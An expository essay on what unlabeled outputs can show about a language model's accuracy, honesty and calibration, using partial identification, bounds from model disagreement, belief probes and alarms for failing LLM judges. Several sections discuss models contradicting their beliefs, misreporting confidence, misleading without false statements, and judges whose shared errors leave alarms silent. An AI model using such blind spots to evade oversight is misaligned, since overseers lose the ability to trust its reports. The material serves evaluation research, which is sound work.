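# What unlabeled outputs can and cannot show about a language model's honesty

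## What it means to identify a quantity from data

People usually measure a language model's accuracy by marking its answers to a test against an answer key. Sometimes nobody has a key, because the questions may be too hard for anyone available to settle or too numerous to check. Whoever oversees the model then wants to know what the answers alone show about its accuracy, its honesty and how far its stated confidence can be trusted. Partial identification, a branch of statistics developed mostly in economics, deals with problems of this kind. An analyst states some assumptions and works out every value of the unknown quantity that fits both the assumptions and the data.

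Suppose an overseer asks a model 100 yes/no questions, and the model answers yes to 60 and no to 40. The overseer can collect more evidence by rewording the questions, asking how confident the model is, or putting the questions to other models. Sometimes the overseer also has access to the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on the way to an answer. The overseer does not see the correct answers or the model's beliefs. Accuracy depends on the correct answers, and so does calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Honesty depends on the model's beliefs, since a model can honestly say something false.

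A model can give the same answer however the overseer phrases the question and still be wrong, so consistency cannot replace an answer key. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) checked this on four sets of finance questions with known correct answers. Of all the wrong answers from two families of frontier models, 60% had a consistency score of 0.8 or higher, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same answer every time. An overseer without the answer key could not have found these errors by looking for inconsistency, because the answers varied little or not at all. The figures may well differ outside finance.

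### The identified set

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, set the problem up with three ingredients: a collection S of possible situations, a function λ that gives the data an observer would see in each situation, and a function θ that gives the quantity of interest in each. For the overseer, a situation is a complete answer key together with the model's 100 answers. λ drops the key and keeps the answers, and θ is the share of answers that match the key. Once the overseer has seen data d, the identified set is

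Θ(d) = { θ(s) : s is in S and λ(s) = d }.

In words, we take every situation in S that would have produced exactly these data and list the accuracy in each. Making an assumption means removing situations from S before we start.

With no assumptions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys. One of them matches the model on every question, which would make its accuracy 100%. The reversed key makes it 0%, and other keys give every whole percentage in between. All of these keys are consistent with the same 60 yeses and 40 noes. Values of an unknown that generate the same observed data are "observationally equivalent", and as Kline and Tamer (2022) point out in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, we cannot use the data to distinguish between them. Accuracy is unidentified here, meaning that every possible accuracy is observationally equivalent to every other.

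Now let the overseer assume that the key is balanced, with 50 yeses and 50 noes. Call the number of correct yes answers a. The remaining 50 − a questions whose true answer is yes must sit among the model's 40 noes, which leaves 40 − (50 − a) = a − 10 correct noes. The total number correct is therefore 2a − 10. Since a cannot be below 10 or above 50, the model got between 10 and 90 questions right. Accuracy is now bounded: the identified set is smaller than the full range and larger than a point. If the overseer assumed instead that every true answer is yes, accuracy would be exactly 60%, and econometricians would call it "point identified". (Usage varies. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification, and treats a single point as a special case of a set.)

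A bound can be correct without being the tightest available. Given a balanced key, the model's accuracy is between 0% and 95%, but the same information narrows the range to 10% to 90%. A bound is sharp when nobody could tighten it without more data or more assumptions. The 10% to 90% bound is sharp because some balanced key produces each endpoint. It still includes impossible values, such as 11%, because 2a − 10 is always even. In harder problems, analysts often settle for what Kline and Tamer call an outer identified set, which is sure to contain the true value but may also contain values that a better argument would exclude. Kline and Tamer do not consider this much of a failing. Sharpness is relative to the analyst's assumptions, and they warn against choosing assumptions to get it.

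Unlabeled answers can still rule out some possible markings of a test. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, describes each possible marking of a two-label test by three counts: how many items in the key have label A, how many of those the test-taker got right, and how many of the B items it got right. A 10-question test has 286 possible markings. If the test-taker chose A four times and B six times, only 35 remain possible. For example, the key cannot have seven A items if the test-taker got three of them and one B item right. If only one of the six B answers was correct, the other five were given to A items, so the test-taker could have got only two of the seven A items right.

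The same count for the overseer's 100 questions starts with 176,851 possible markings and ends with 2,501. This eliminates almost 99% of the possibilities, but the remaining ones still include every accuracy from 0% to 100%. So a method's usefulness depends on whether the remaining possibilities all give the same value for the quantity the overseer cares about, not on how many it eliminates.

### When no value fits

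Suppose the overseer assumes that the key is balanced and that the model is at least 95% accurate. If the key is balanced, a model that gives 60 yeses can be at most 90% accurate. No key fits both assumptions and the 60 yeses, so the identified set is empty and at least one of the assumptions is false. The overseer can learn this without any labels, but can't tell from the answers alone which assumption is false.

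The economist Charles Manski gives a medical example with the same structure in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). The records of three clinicians, taken separately, limit the probability that a patient survives to 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If the three groups of patients have the same survival probability, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. If the third interval were 0.65–1 instead, it would not overlap with the second, so the groups could not all have the same survival probability.

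Many assumptions cannot be refuted by data. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates refutable assumptions, which can empty the identified set if they are false, from non-refutable ones, which can shrink it but never empty it. Her example of a non-refutable assumption is that missing data resemble the observed data. An overseer makes this assumption by supposing that a model is as accurate on questions nobody can check as on those somebody has checked. The assumption turns a range of possible accuracies into a single number, but no set of answers could contradict it, so its consistency with the data is not evidence for it.

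A very narrow identified set also deserves some suspicion. Molinari warns, drawing on work by Maria Ponomareva and Elie Tamer, that false assumptions can make a set spuriously tight as well as empty. Suppose the overseer keeps the assumption of a balanced key and also assumes accuracy of at least 90%. The set is then exactly 90%, but only because the two assumptions nearly contradict each other. Assuming accuracy of at least 91% would leave the set empty.

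What to do after the data refute an assumption is less settled. Masten and Poirier (2018), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, gradually relax the assumption until some value fits the data again, and call the smallest relaxation that achieves this the falsification point. In one of their examples, no value fits the data under the strict assumption, and a relaxation of 0.1 (on a scale where 0 is the strict version) is just enough. The assumption must therefore be wrong by at least 0.1, but it could be wrong by more.

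### From 100 answers to 1,000,000

So far the unknown has been accuracy on 100 particular questions. The overseer saw all 100 answers, so there was no sampling error. Sampling error appears when the questions are a random draw from a large pool and the overseer wants to estimate accuracy on the whole pool.

If the model answers yes to 60 of 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of questions to which it would answer yes runs from about 50.4% to 69.6%. With 600,000 yeses out of 1,000,000, the interval runs from 59.9% to 60.1%. The extra answers nearly eliminate the uncertainty about how often the model would answer yes, but they don't narrow the identified set for its accuracy on the pool, which with no assumptions is 0% to 100% in both cases.

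If we now assume a balanced key for the whole pool, and the model says yes to a share p of the pool, where p is at least one half, its accuracy lies between p − 0.5 and 1.5 − p. With 100 answers, the overseer can estimate these limits only roughly, and the lower one might be anywhere from 0.4% to 19.6%. With 1,000,000 answers, the overseer can place the limits at 10% and 90%, to within a tenth of a point. More data therefore locate the limits more precisely but do not narrow the 80-point gap between them.

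The economist Tjalling Koopmans formally distinguished identification from statistical inference in 1949. In a passage Manski quotes at length, he imagined an investigator who already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, as if from unlimited data, and asked what would remain unknown. The identification problem is whatever remains. According to Basse and Bojinov, identification concerns what there is to learn from data, while statistical inference concerns how to learn it. Molinari adds that a larger sample does not reduce an identification problem, which calls for a different and better type of data. For the overseer, the obvious candidate is labels, even if only for some of the questions.

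Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show how badly a larger sample can fail when the data are language models' yes/no reports. Their unknown is prevalence, the share of items whose true label is yes. A value θ belongs to the identified set if there is some distribution of reports for true-yes items, q₁, and some distribution for true-no items, q₀, that satisfy the stated assumptions and blend into the distribution p that the analyst observes:

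p = (1 − θ) q₀ + θ q₁.

Suppose the assumptions allow the reports to be unrelated to the truth, whatever the prevalence. Chen and colleagues prove that any procedure that always reports an interval and covers the true prevalence at least 95% of the time must then report the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, regardless of sample size. An interval that reliably shrinks as unlabeled reports accumulate therefore depends on a further assumption, whether or not its author states it.

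### Manski and the price of assumptions

Economists used partial identification before it had that name. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) begins with the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 studied the slope of a line relating two quantities when both are measured with error. Frisch showed that the true slope must lie between two limits, and insisted that the observed correlations give no basis for choosing any number between them. He called the interval a "possibility set". A decade later, Jacob Marschak and William Andrews bounded the relation between firms' inputs and outputs. Some of their limits came from assumptions about the firms, for instance that the best firm was at least four and at most five times as good as the worst.

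These papers had almost no influence on applied work for half a century, and Tamer says the reason is unclear. It may be partly that people find bounds disappointing. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of survey non-response. Manski reports that by 1977 Cochran had come to think the resulting values were too large to be useful.

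Manski turned scattered results into a research program. In his 1989 paper, as Molinari recounts it, he asked how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later, when interviewers can find only some of the people they first spoke to. He assumed nothing about the people they couldn't find, so the width of the resulting bound equals the share of people missing. An overseer with no labels is like an interviewer who found nobody. Manski extended the approach to treatment effects in 1990, and the term "partial identification" came into common use in the early 2000s.

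The introduction to *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) starts from the premise that inference always requires assumptions as well as data. With the same data, stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, and strong enough assumptions give certainty. But the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The overseer's 100 questions are a small example of this tradeoff.

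| Assumed number of questions whose true answer is yes | Accuracy compatible with 60 yeses and 40 noes |
|---|---|
| No assumption | 0% to 100% |
| Between 40 and 60 | 0% to 100% |
| Between 45 and 55 | 5% to 95% |
| Exactly 50 | 10% to 90% |
| Exactly 90 | 50% to 70% |
| All 100 | 60% |

The assumption in the second row is substantive but doesn't help identify the quantity. The assumption in the last row gives an exact answer, but an overseer would need an unusual reason to believe it. "Exactly 50" is credible if whoever wrote the test deliberately balanced it, and wishful otherwise. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the answer's credibility depends entirely on where the assumption came from.

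Manski regards credibility as subjective and offers no way to measure it. He notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" using "believable" and "believable" using "credible". The lack of a measure is a gap in the approach, because two reasonable overseers could settle on different rows of the table. They would still agree that the rows above their own are safe. Manski therefore argues for reporting results under weak assumptions first, since people who disagree about the strong assumptions can still accept those results.

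Cochran's complaint that wide bounds are useless is also partly right. An overseer deciding whether to deploy a model gets little help from an accuracy range of "10% to 90%". But replacing that range with 60% because a decision is due would not tell the overseer any more about the model's accuracy. Tamer cites a 1950 rule from Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl that a statistical model's assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, not from the wish to identify a quantity of interest.

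## Truthfulness, honesty and calibration are different unknowns

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define truthfulness and honesty using two descriptions of an agent's environment, one of how the world works and one of how the agent thinks it works. Suppose someone asks about a variable Y, such as whether a patient has a disease. The answer y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if the agent gives no other value a higher probability, given what it has observed:

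P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′,

where P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the agent's best guess. An agent that considers yes 51% likely is honest if it answers yes, and at exactly 50% either answer is honest. A questioner might instead want to know whether the agent firmly believes anything about the variable in question, or how probable it considers each value. They accept that each of these readings would need its own definition of honesty, but choose the best guess because it is conceptually clearer and because language models mostly assert facts in conversation. They also assume that the agent and the questioner divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart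 in the agent's picture of the world.

### Four kinds of answer

Friedl and colleagues use the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside, and the linesmen are right 99% of the time. Suppose a linesman reports offside and the referee believes him. If the referee calls offside, his call is honest, and it is also right unless the linesman made a mistake. If he lets play continue because someone bribed him, his call is dishonest and usually wrong, but it is right by accident when the linesman made a mistake.

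| | Belief is right | Belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer matches belief** | Honest and right | Honest and wrong |
| **Answer contradicts belief** | Dishonest and wrong | Dishonest but right by accident |

An honest referee can also be wrong because he misjudges good evidence. In another version of the example, the linesmen are always right but the referee wrongly suspects they have taken bribes. He ignores a correct report and disallows a good goal.

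Theorem 4.1 of the same paper gives conditions that rule out both kinds of honest mistake. First, the agent must be "in a position to correctly guess" the answer. This means that whatever the agent observes, one value must be the most likely, and that value must be the true one with probability 1. Linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet this condition. Friedl and colleagues prove that when it holds, anyone with the same observations and a correct model of the world could assign the true answer a probability of 1.

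The second condition is that the agent is capable, meaning that its regret (the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy) stays below some bound δ under a wide range of changes to the environment. Using an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, Friedl and colleagues show that the agent's probabilities then differ from the correct ones by at most Cδ, where C is a constant. The correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the true answer must be the agent's best guess, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

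The theorem holds for "almost all" environments in which the agent makes a single decision, that decision affects its reward directly rather than by changing the world, and no single policy is best however the environment behaves. The proof shows that a capability threshold exists but doesn't give a number that an overseer could compare with a real model. An agent above the threshold knows the answer but can still say something else, and the paper's main results explain why training on feedback cannot guarantee that it will be honest.

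### What a complete answer key leaves open

Suppose someone gives our overseer a complete answer key to the 100 yes/no questions, and 70 of the model's answers match it. The overseer now knows that accuracy is exactly 70%. But the 30 wrong answers could be honest mistakes or lies, and some of the 70 right answers could be lies that happened to be true.

Suppose the overseer also learns that the model's beliefs are right on 90 of the questions, but not which 90. Let x be the number of answers that were dishonest but right by accident. The other 70 − x right answers were honest, so they account for 70 − x of the 90 right beliefs. On the remaining 20 + x questions where the model's belief was right, its answer was wrong and therefore dishonest. Adding the x answers that were right by accident gives 20 + 2x dishonest answers. Each of those x answers requires a wrong belief, and the model has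 only ten, so x is between 0 and 10. The model therefore contradicted its beliefs on at least 20 questions and at most 40.

The general case works the same way. Let a be the share of right answers, k the share of right beliefs, and x the share of answers that were dishonest but right. The other three shares are:

- honest and right: a − x
- dishonest and wrong: k − a + x
- honest and wrong: 1 − k − x

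None of these can be negative, so x must be at least 0 and at least a − k, and at most a and at most 1 − k. The share of dishonest answers is d = 2x + k − a. Putting in the smallest and largest possible x gives

|a − k| ≤ d ≤ min(a + k, 2 − a − k).

These bounds are sharp, since every permitted x describes a possible pattern of answers and beliefs. (With more than two options per question, the upper limit becomes 2 − a − k or 1, whichever is smaller, because a model can then replace one wrong answer with another.)

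With a = 0.7 and k = 0.9, the range is 0.2 to 0.4, as in the example. If the overseer knows only that k is at least 0.95, the range is 0.25 to 0.35. If k is unknown, the range is 0 to 1, so honesty is unidentified even when every answer is labeled. A model with k = 0.7 could have been honest every time, and a model with k = 0.3 could have contradicted its beliefs every time.

A model can be dishonest even if its answers are exactly as accurate as its beliefs. If 70% of its answers and 70% of its beliefs are correct (a = k = 0.7), up to 60% of the answers could be dishonest, because false answers that contradict correct beliefs are offset in the totals by true answers that contradict wrong beliefs. When k is at least as large as a, and the two add up to at least 1, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on honesty is 2(1 − k), or twice the share of wrong beliefs, so the bounds are tight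 only when the model's beliefs are nearly always right.

At k = 1 the gap closes and the share of dishonest answers is 1 − a. Theorem 4.1 describes agents with k = 1, so in the language of partial identification its conditions are strong enough to reduce a range to a point. These conditions are plausible for questions that the model's evidence settles completely, but not for forecasts or for a diagnosis from incomplete records. For other questions, the overseer would need to learn k by measuring the model's beliefs separately, which is itself a hard problem.

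### Honesty about confidence

A model can honestly give its best guess but be dishonest about how sure it is, for example by replying "yes, I'm 95% sure" when it considers yes 60% likely.

Calibration is distinct from both truthfulness and honesty. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a weather forecast. When a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Two forecasters might both be privately 90% sure of rain on each of a set of days, of which 70% turn out wet. If one announces 90% and the other 70%, the first is honest but overconfident, while the second is perfectly calibrated but has misreported her confidence. If asked only whether it would rain, both would honestly say yes and be right 70% of the time. We could use the weather records to work out each forecaster's accuracy and calibration,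 but not to tell which of them had reported her real confidence.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A model may accurately report beliefs that are miscalibrated, or it may state probabilities that don't reflect what drives its decisions, perhaps because fine-tuning has distorted how it expresses uncertainty. To look for the second problem, they asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient's true condition, also knowing its decision should not help predict that condition.

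In their four medical settings, the models' decisions helped predict the diagnosis, so the models had relevant information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Passing this test is only weak evidence of honesty, since an agent that reports random probabilities and acts at random would also pass. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check whether decisions shift systematically as the stated probability rises. Their first test requires the true diagnoses, so an overseer without labels could not run it.

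### Hard cases

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a dataset researchers use to test models' beliefs includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. A model that picked up this belief from its training text is honest when it repeats it, but a model whose best guess is more than five is dishonest if it says five because people expect to hear it. Both models give the same answer, and if the answer key contains the same misconception, both are also scored as accurate.

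**Role play.** Suppose a user asks a model to play a murderer and then asks where it was on the night of the crime. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is engaging in strategic deception (systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome) or just following an instruction. Friedl and colleagues' definition has no condition about intent, so the verdict depends on whether the overseer counts the character's line as the model's own answer, which the overseer has to decide before calculating anything.

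Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. Honesty is relative to what the model has observed, including the prompt, so a model can contradict what it said in another conversation and be honest both times.

Being honest in this sense doesn't rule out deception either. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open-source models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false.

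In Friedl and colleagues' setup, an answer is always a value of the variable in question, so a refusal such as "I'd rather not say" is neither honest nor dishonest. Treating refusals as wrong answers can make an honest model look dishonest. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions honestly, gets 70 of them right, and declines the other 20 although it has the right belief about each, so its beliefs are right on 90 questions. If the overseer marks the refusals as wrong, then a = 0.7 and k = 0.9, and the formula implies that at least 20% of the answers were dishonest when none were. The overseer should calculate a and k only on the questions that the model answered, and report refusals separately. However, a model that says "I don't know" when it knows the answer has misreported its confidence.

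**Inconsistent beliefs.** Hendrycks and colleagues proposed catching dishonest models by looking for inconsistency, because a model that contradicts itself must have said something it doesn't believe. This follows only if the model's beliefs are consistent and don't change between answers. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. The researchers argued with 16 models about basic facts and found ways to make models abandon them, though some newer models held out longer. In one conversation, a model accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers established that they and the model were friends and that friends trust each other. The transcript doesn't show whether the model changed its belief or said something it didn't believe. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little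 exact probabilistic coherence in models' internal representations and treats coherence as a matter of degree.

Whether an answer is honest also depends on whose beliefs we mean. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses whether a mind belongs to a model, a persona, or a single running instance, and notes that simultaneous instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured something close to this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the instances started with. If beliefs belong to instances, one instance can say yes and another no, and both can be honest. If a model has only a single belief, at least one of those answers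 is dishonest, unless the model considers yes and no equally likely.

### Do language models have beliefs?

So far we have assumed that the model has beliefs to contradict. Levinstein and Herrmann began to doubt this when they tried to find such beliefs. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to classify statements as true or false, on Meta's LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters. The probes were right about 81–83% of the time on a set of scientific statements, but only 37–41% of the time on negated versions such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not reliably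 in others.

Even an accurate probe might not be detecting beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine forecasting stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts would be excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but he wouldn't believe them, since he buys stocks according to his own predictions. So in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) require more than accuracy. An internal state counts as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate where we would expect the model to know the answer, coherent across negations and rewordings, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. They report weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. If no internal state meets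 these standards, they don't think it would be helpful to attribute beliefs to language models.

Others go further and argue that language models cannot have beliefs at all. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences of words. Levinstein and Herrmann, despite their own negative results, reject this argument because it infers how a system works from what the system is for. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies, and keeping track of what is true may likewise be a good way to predict text. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, also reply to the parrot argument and to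 the claim that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that we can attribute beliefs to a model without assuming that its states are equivalent to human ones, as we can with animals.

Smolin and Wilder's reply has the most data behind it. They gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case, they used some of the responses to infer a single number representing the model's degree of belief, then used that number to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80–95% of the time (chance would be 50%), but they were much worse for weaker models. Inferring two numbers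 per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

This partly answers the worry that models' behavior is too limited and erratic to infer beliefs from, at least in yes/no decision problems. Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The inferred number is also a doubtful test of honesty, because a model that skewed all 16 responses in the same direction would look as coherent as a sincere one. The number would then reflect the position the model consistently took, which may not be its belief.

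Basse and Bojinov's framework assumes that the quantity of interest has a value in every possible situation. If the skeptics are right that a model has no beliefs, then k and d have no values, so its honesty is undefined and more data could not fix that. If belief comes in degrees, as Herrmann and Levinstein suggest, honesty may be well defined for questions about capital cities and poorly defined for questions where the model's answer changes with the wording. Accuracy and calibration don't have this problem, because neither is defined in terms of belief.

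## What agreement and disagreement show without assumptions

Suppose the overseer has one model's answers to 100 yes/no questions and knows nothing about the answer key. As we saw earlier, the answers are consistent with every accuracy from 0% to 100%. The possible keys also come in pairs, because reversing every answer in a key swaps the model's right and wrong answers. If the model's accuracy is a under one key, it is 1 − a under the reversed key. For example, the same answers that are 85% accurate under one key are 15% accurate under its reverse.

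Adding more models doesn't remove this symmetry, because reversing the answer key flips all of their accuracies at once. The symmetry can remain even under the strong assumption that judges' errors are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) note in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* that an overseer can then use unlabeled answers to narrow the judges' accuracies to two exact solutions, but someone still has to choose between them. If one of the judges is always right or always wrong, checking a single question is enough to choose.

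### Two models

Now suppose a second model answers the same questions, and the two models disagree on a share d of them. Where they disagree, one said yes and the other said no, so exactly one is right. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Let g be the share of all questions on which both are right, and let w be the share on which they disagree and model 1 is right. Their accuracies are

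a₁ = g + w and a₂ = g + d − w,

where g can be anything from 0 to 1 − d and w can be anything from 0 to d. Adding the two accuracies gives 2g + d, and subtracting them gives 2w − d. It follows that

d ≤ a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 − d and |a₁ − a₂| ≤ d.

The bounds are sharp, because each permitted combination of g and w occurs under some key. These inequalities appeared earlier in another form, as the limits on how often a model's answers contradict its beliefs. Here the second model replaces the beliefs, and d is known.

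With 20 disagreements in 100 questions, the accuracies sum to between 20% and 180% and differ by at most 20 points. The models cannot both be more than 90% accurate or both be less than 10% accurate. But either model could still have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. If model 1 is right every time, model 2 is 80% accurate, and if model 1 is wrong every time, model 2 is 20% accurate.

If the models never disagree, their accuracies must be equal, but could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Rare disagreement therefore shows that the models are about equally accurate, but reveals little about how accurate they are. If they disagree on every question, their accuracies must sum to 100%, but one model could be always right and the other always wrong.

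This makes disagreement more useful to an overseer who already knows something about one of the models. If model 1 is 95% accurate on these questions and the models disagree on 20 of them, model 2 must be between 75% and 85% accurate. The overseer could also label just the 20 disagreements to find the exact difference between the models' accuracies, 2w − d. Labels for the other 80 questions wouldn't change this difference because it doesn't depend on g, but without them each model's accuracy could still lie anywhere in an 80-point range.

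Other scores don't always work this way. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive items it finds. Two classifiers disagree on three of ten items. Labels for those three items show which classifier is more accurate, but either one could have the higher F1 score, depending on the labels of the other seven.

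Machine learning researchers usually state the upper limit in terms of errors, saying that the average error rate of two models is at least half their rate of disagreement. Equivalently, Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, say that two networks can disagree anywhere from zero to twice their error rate. They trained the same kind of network twice with different random seeds and found that the disagreement rate was very close to the error rate. If that held in general, an overseer could estimate a model's error rate from unlabeled data alone. But it is an empirical regularity, and the bound also allows the two networks to make identical mistakes and never disagree.

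*Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) gives an extreme example of this, a learning algorithm that always produces the same answer. Two models from such an algorithm never disagree, however often they are wrong. The paper also shows that the lower bound on error rises if the two models are assumed to come from independent training runs of the same algorithm. A disagreement rate of 20% then implies an average error of at least 11.3%, compared with at least 10% without assumptions.

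### More models, more options

When three or more models answer the same yes/no questions, their average accuracy is highest if the majority answer is right on every question and lowest if it is wrong on every question. Suppose three models are unanimous on 70 of 100 questions and split two to one on the other 30. If the majority is always right, the models give 210 right answers on the first 70 questions and 60 on the rest, for a total of 270 out of 300. Their average accuracy is therefore at most 90%. If the majority is always wrong, only the 30 minority answers are right, so their average accuracy is at least 10%. A fourth model that always sided with the majority would raise the upper limit, because it would add answers but no new disagreements.

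Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, consider agents whose outputs depend on the truth only through a shared representation, meaning the features of each item that all the agents respond to. They prove that no statistic calculated from these outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one, however many agents there are. For example, several models might accept a statement whenever it sounds like a textbook. They would accept the same statements whether the ones that sound like textbooks were the true ones or the false ones, but their accuracy would be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

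The range is narrower if the verdicts include randomness unrelated to the truth. If the panel accepts textbook-sounding statements 90% of the time and other statements 10% of the time, its accuracy must be between 10% and 90%. Chang and Zhang also describe a hypothetical conference where three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers. Unless the reviewers' errors are independent, the recommendations are equally consistent with human experts accepting all 200 papers or none.

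When questions have more than two options, two models that disagree can both be wrong, so the lower limit on the sum of their accuracies falls from d to 0. The upper limit of 2 − d and the limit on the difference don't change. With 20 disagreements in 100 questions, the models still can't both exceed 90% accuracy, but they could both be at 0%. The answer key also no longer has a unique opposite, because ruling out one answer leaves more than one that could be right.

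Having several answer options makes agreement more informative only to the extent that models choose different wrong answers when both are wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models that answer questions about images were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the answers between questions reduced this to 26–27%, so the models tended to make the same mistakes. On 134 of the benchmark's 1,500 questions, every usable answer was the same option, but the official key gave a different one. Some of these may be errors in the key, and others may be errors that the models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that agreement alone does not distinguish being right together from being wrong together.

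### Alarms for failing judges

The disagreement bounds concern overall accuracy, which can be high even for a judge that never catches a false statement. If 90% of statements are true, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. An overseer may therefore want every judge to reach some minimum accuracy on true and false statements separately. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues designed an alarm that goes off when the judges' verdicts show that at least one judge falls short of such a requirement.

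To use the alarm, the overseer takes each possible count of true labels in the key and checks whether each judge's tally of verdicts would allow that judge to meet the requirement. If no count works for all the judges at once, at least one judge fails the requirement.

In one test, Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo graded 281 answers that Google's PaLM 2 had given to arithmetic problems. Suppose we require each judge to be right about more than half of the incorrect answers and more than half of the correct ones. Mistral Large marked only 27 answers as incorrect, so it can meet this requirement only if PaLM 2 got at most 53 wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers as correct, so it can meet the requirement only if PaLM 2 got at most 93 right, and therefore at least 188 wrong. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one of the two judges fails the requirement, whatever the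 correct answers are.

The real answer key confirms that something was wrong. PaLM 2 got 237 answers wrong, and Mistral Large marked 26 of them as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked 211 of them as wrong but accepted only 21 of the 44 correct answers, so it failed the requirement too, though narrowly. Claude Haiku met the requirement.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, extends the method to three labels. His example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges read two chatbots' answers and pick the better one or call a tie. The two judges are GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, and the majority view of other human experts is the answer key.

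| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Panel's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Experts' majority view | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| A key that suits both judges | 6 | 15 | 4 |

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off if we require both judges to be more than 50% accurate on every label. This is a mistake. An answer key with the counts in the last row of the table fits all 25 pairs of verdicts, and under it both judges are right at least two thirds of the time on every label. GPT-4 is right on 4 of 6, 15 of 15 and 3 of 4, and the panel is right on 5 of 6, 10 of 15 and 4 of 4.

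The alarm does go off for any requirement above two thirds. The panel chose the second answer only 10 times, so the key could have at most 14 cases where the second answer is better. GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times and called 3 ties, so the key could have at most 5 cases where the first answer is better and at most 4 ties. These limits account for at most 23 of the 25 comparisons.

Measured against the experts' majority view, both judges fail the 50% requirement. The panel was right in only one of the four cases where the experts preferred the first answer, and GPT-4 identified only one of the seven ties. The alarm stays silent because both judges would have passed under a different answer key. An alarm therefore proves that some judge has failed, but silence is not evidence that the judges are good, since judges that all fail in the same way will never set it off.

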